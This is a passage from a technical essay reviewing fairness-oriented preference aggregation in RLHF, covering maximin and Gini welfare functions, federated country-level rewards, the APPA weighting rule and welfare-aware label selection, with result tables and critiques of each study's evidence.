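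The theorem compares a shared policy with one built for a single group. When groups want different things, maximin and Gini policies also fall short of the single-group policy. The result is a good argument against pooling, but it doesn't favour maximin over other ways of combining separate rewards.

Their method works as follows:

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models, and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices.
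2. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own annotators, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Calculate each group's average reward under the current policy and find the lowest.
4. Update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward alone, then return to the third step.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while maximin produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two aims are compatible, so neither group had to give up much.

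A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different tastes. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, and the clustering step put every annotator in the right group after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4, using each group's tastes as the criterion, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. Each cell gives the percentage for the first group and then the second, which is the minority when the sizes differ.

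| Training reward | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over two learned rewards | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| One pooled reward, equal groups | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| One pooled reward, ten to one | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

Pooling hurt the minority. In the first pair, where the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the pooled reward model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

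Maximin had the highest minimum score and the highest total in every pair, so every generalized Gini function ranks it first. The experiment therefore can't help in choosing between flat and steep weights. It also doesn't separate the effect of maximin from that of learning two rewards, because Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a model on the average of the two. With 50 test prompts, the standard error of each percentage is about 7 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The minority's poor result under ten-to-one pooling is more convincing because it appeared in all three pairs.

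Other researchers have kept the aim of improving results for the worst-off group but changed how the system learns. In 2024 Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues published Group Robust Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Learning a reward for each group can be difficult when one group supplies few comparisons. SharedRep-RLHF, which Arpan Mukherjee, Marcello Bullo and Deniz Gündüz published in 2026, uses a representation shared between groups, much as Zhong and colleagues' method does.

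### Countries as groups

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared rules for combining rewards from many groups. In federated training, each group keeps its own data and sends only its scores to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and the model being trained was a version of Google's Gemma with about two billion parameters.

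The model received a survey question, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, and had to give a probability for each answer or rank the answers by popularity. A separate predictor, PluralLLM, estimated how people in each country would respond. Each country's reward measured how closely the model's output matched the estimate for that country.

The server combined the countries' rewards by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by using an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with a poor record. The table shows the results for ranking when the reward was the Borda score, which gives credit for each answer in its correct place, with more credit for places near the top.

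| Training | Average across countries | Worst-off country |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on population-averaged preferences only | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-off country, but its results table lists that figure as the rule's average score. According to the table, plain averaging produced the highest score for the worst-off country. When the rules are ranked by a weighted average of the lowest score and the mean, the adaptive rule comes first unless the lowest score gets more than 60 percent of the weight.

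Training on the minimum helped the worst-off country less than training on the average did, probably because the rule took the minimum separately for each answer. Like the step-by-step scoring that selected amber at the crossing, this rule can rank answers that serve every country equally badly above answers that favour different countries in turn, even if taking turns would give every country a higher average. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the groups' averages before each update.

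For some of the other rewards, the comparison is a weak test of the adaptive rule. The rule switches to plain averaging when a fairness index, which measures how similar the countries' rewards are, reaches 0.9. On two of the measures for predicting probabilities, the index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before reinforcement learning began. Unless it fell below 0.9 during training, the adaptive rule was identical to plain averaging. When Srewa and colleagues used either measure as the reward, the two rules also had the same average and worst-off scores on the first of these measures.

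### APPA and the size of the gap

The next version of the adaptive rule raises the threshold to 0.99. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, tested it on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. They reused the national surveys and added OpinionQA, a collection of American surveys with demographic groups such as Protestants, men and people in the South.

APPA keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's rewards and gives the group a weight of

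$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}.$$

The ratio between two groups' weights depends only on the gap between their records. If one group's record is 0.01 lower than another's, its weight is 1.1 times as large. A gap of 0.1 makes it 2.7 times as large, and a gap of 0.2 makes it 7.4 times. Under the standard Gini weights, the worst-off of ten groups has 19 times the weight of the best-off, however small the gap between them.

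These are exactly the rates at which the exponential function with $a = 10$ trades one group's gains against another's. APPA combines the weighted rewards by applying an exponential to each one, averaging the results and taking the logarithm. With many groups, each weight is small, so the outcome is nearly proportional to the weighted sum. While the adaptive weights are active, APPA is therefore close to maximizing a prioritarian function of the groups' average rewards.

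The table gives the average score across groups and then the score of the worst-off group for the two larger models. Higher scores are better, but the tasks use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, probabilities, Gemma | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Countries, probabilities, Llama | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
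| Countries, ranking, Gemma | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Countries, ranking, Llama | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| US groups, probabilities, Gemma | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
| US groups, probabilities, Llama | 0.859, 0.824 | 0.856, 0.811 | 0.872, 0.841 |
| US groups, ranking, Gemma | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking, Llama | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |

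APPA had the best score for the worst-off group in seven of the eight rows. The smallest model, Qwen, also did best with APPA on the national surveys. For predicting probabilities in the American surveys, however, training Qwen on the minimum gave an average of 0.823, compared with 0.780 for APPA.

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst-off group's score by up to 28 percent over averaging. That figure matches the third row, where the score is 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. But Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-off country on this task before any training, so averaging made the score worse and APPA's gain over the original model is only 6 percent. In the other seven rows, APPA's advantage over averaging runs from 2 to 17 percent. The paper gives one figure for each configuration and doesn't report how much results vary over repeated training runs.

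APPA also had a higher average than the averaging rule in seven of the eight rows. If training always found the best policy, no rule could beat averaging on this measure. Some of APPA's advantage must therefore come from how training went rather than from a better trade-off between groups, perhaps from chance or from weights that happened to help PPO learn.

The adaptive weights may also have been nearly equal for much of training. In the first row, the worst-off country ended training 0.018 below the mean. If the running averages showed the same gap, that country's weight would have been only 1.2 times that of a country at the mean. By then the fairness index had passed 0.99, so APPA had already switched to plain averaging.

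A Gini version would be easy to build. It would sort the groups by their running averages and assign fixed weights by rank, without a switch to averaging. With ten groups, the standard weights would give the worst-off group 1.9 times an equal share even when the groups were almost level. The two rules differ most in that case, and Gini training would also have the most trouble there, because the groups would keep changing places. Comparing the results under Gini welfare would require every group's average score, but Srewa and colleagues show those scores only in charts, for eight selected groups in each survey.

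### Choosing whose labels to collect

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function before training begins. In its scenario, a developer can afford human labels for only a fifth of the comparisons, and a language model predicts the rest from short profiles of the people concerned. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. A person's utility is the accuracy of the labels representing their preferences, calculated as one minus the mean squared error.

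This utility has a clear zero and unit, so it avoids the problem of comparing rewards between people. But it measures how well the data describe someone rather than how well the trained model serves them.

Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, has four steps:

1. A base model estimates the probability that each person prefers one response to the other.
2. Three other models make their own estimates. The method uses their average to predict how large the base model's error is.
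3. The developer requests the true label that would raise estimated welfare most.
4. The method updates that person's estimated accuracy and returns to the third step until the budget runs out.

The welfare function is a sum of powers. Its most inequality-averse setting in the main tests corresponds to the power mean with $\varepsilon = 6$, applied after adding 0.5 to every utility. Adding 0.5 reduces the priority given to people who are worse off. A gain to someone with utility 0.77 counts 1.8 times as much as the same gain to someone with utility 0.90, compared with about 2.5 times without the addition.

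The main tests used four collections of personas, which are invented people with synthetic preferences. Without any true labels, average accuracy was about 82 on a 100-point scale, and the worst-off tenth averaged 77 to 78. Requesting a random fifth of the labels raised these to about 85 and 82. The new method raised them to about 90 and 87, even when it maximized the plain average.

Switching from the plain average to the inequality-averse setting added only 0.08 to 0.29 points for the worst-off tenth, probably because people with inaccurate labels gain the most from a true one, so the plain average already directs many requests to them. Doubling the weight of a tenth chosen in advance, while otherwise using the plain average, raised that group's accuracy by 9 to 10 points but lowered both the overall average and the worst-off tenth's accuracy.

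The welfare setting mattered even less after training. Ding and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on the labels with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. In two of the collections, results for four welfare settings differed by no more than 0.13 points on any measure. Choosing labels by the new method instead of at random improved results by at least 0.37 points.

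The training step itself gives every comparison equal weight. The model also sees each person's profile, so it can adapt its answer to that person. Rank-weighted training is meant to settle conflicts over a single shared response, but here people compete only for labels.

Replacing the power function with a Gini function would also require a different selection method. Ding and colleagues prove that requesting labels one at a time finds the best allocation for their estimated objective, which adds up a separate term for each person. Under Gini weights, however, the value of one person's label depends on everyone else's accuracy. Suppose three people have accuracies of 50, 50 and 90, the weights from least to most accurate are 5, 3 and 1, and the budget is two labels. One label would add 1 point of accuracy for either of the first two people, while the third person would gain 4 points from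 a first label and 3.5 from a second. Choosing one label at a time gives both to the third person and raises the weighted sum by 7.5, but giving one to each of the others raises it by 8.

### Which objectives penalize levelling down

A Gini function with positive weights penalizes levelling down. So do the average, APPA and the power functions used to choose labels, and all the functions used to choose consensus statements except the minimum.

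Maximin itself does not discourage needless losses to the better-off group, so in the training method of Chakraborty and colleagues, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model does so. Taking the minimum separately for each answer is worse, since it can select a policy that lowers every group's average. Taking the maximum gives no weight to losses for any group except the best-served one.

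The fairness index used in the national survey experiments can reward levelling down, because it depends only on how far apart the groups' scores are relative to their mean. When Srewa and colleagues first trained Gemma to imitate the most common answers, its average score on the ranking task fell from 0.461 to 0.339 and its score for the worst-off country fell from 0.434 to 0.329, but the index rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.831. APPA uses the index only to decide when to switch to averaging, so the training doesn't reward such a change, but anyone comparing finished models by the index would count it as an improvement.

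### How well simulated groups represent people

The consensus experiment was the only one in which the people whose opinions went into the system also rated its output. In the other studies, software supplied the preferences, the evaluation or both. Such tests can show whether an algorithm balances preferences that the researchers specified, but they are much weaker evidence that real members of a badly served group would be better off.

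The survey experiments use real answers only indirectly. Each country answered only some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues used estimates from a predictor, PluralLLM, both as the targets and to score the trained models. If these estimates are wrong for a country, a model that matches them will appear to serve that country well, and a rule that favours the worst off will give that country too little weight.

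Even a perfect prediction of survey answers would not show how well a chatbot serves someone. A person who thinks Germany has too much influence may still want a balanced explanation of how the European Union works. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish matching the distribution of a population's answers from covering its range of views and from following a particular perspective when asked. The survey experiments test only the first.

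Averages can also hide errors within a group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other favour an answer. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the overall share of 50 percent correctly. The same could happen to regions or generations within a country. Dividing the population more finely would expose such errors but would leave fewer respondents in each group. The American groups also overlap, so a conservative Protestant man from the South belongs to four of them, and rank weights over groups would count his views four times.

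Simulators may also be least accurate for the people a rank-weighted function is meant to protect. In the label-collection study, guessing fifty-fifty on every comparison would score 75. The base model scored only 77 to 78 for the worst-off tenth of personas, so by this measure its labels for them were barely better than that guess. Real people could be easier or harder to predict than these personas, whose preferences were also synthetic.

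Ding and colleagues added a test with 13 human raters, who ranked responses from four models for 96 combinations of persona and prompt. The model trained with their method had an average rank of 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for training on every true label. The raters judged whether each response suited the persona, not whether they would have wanted it themselves.
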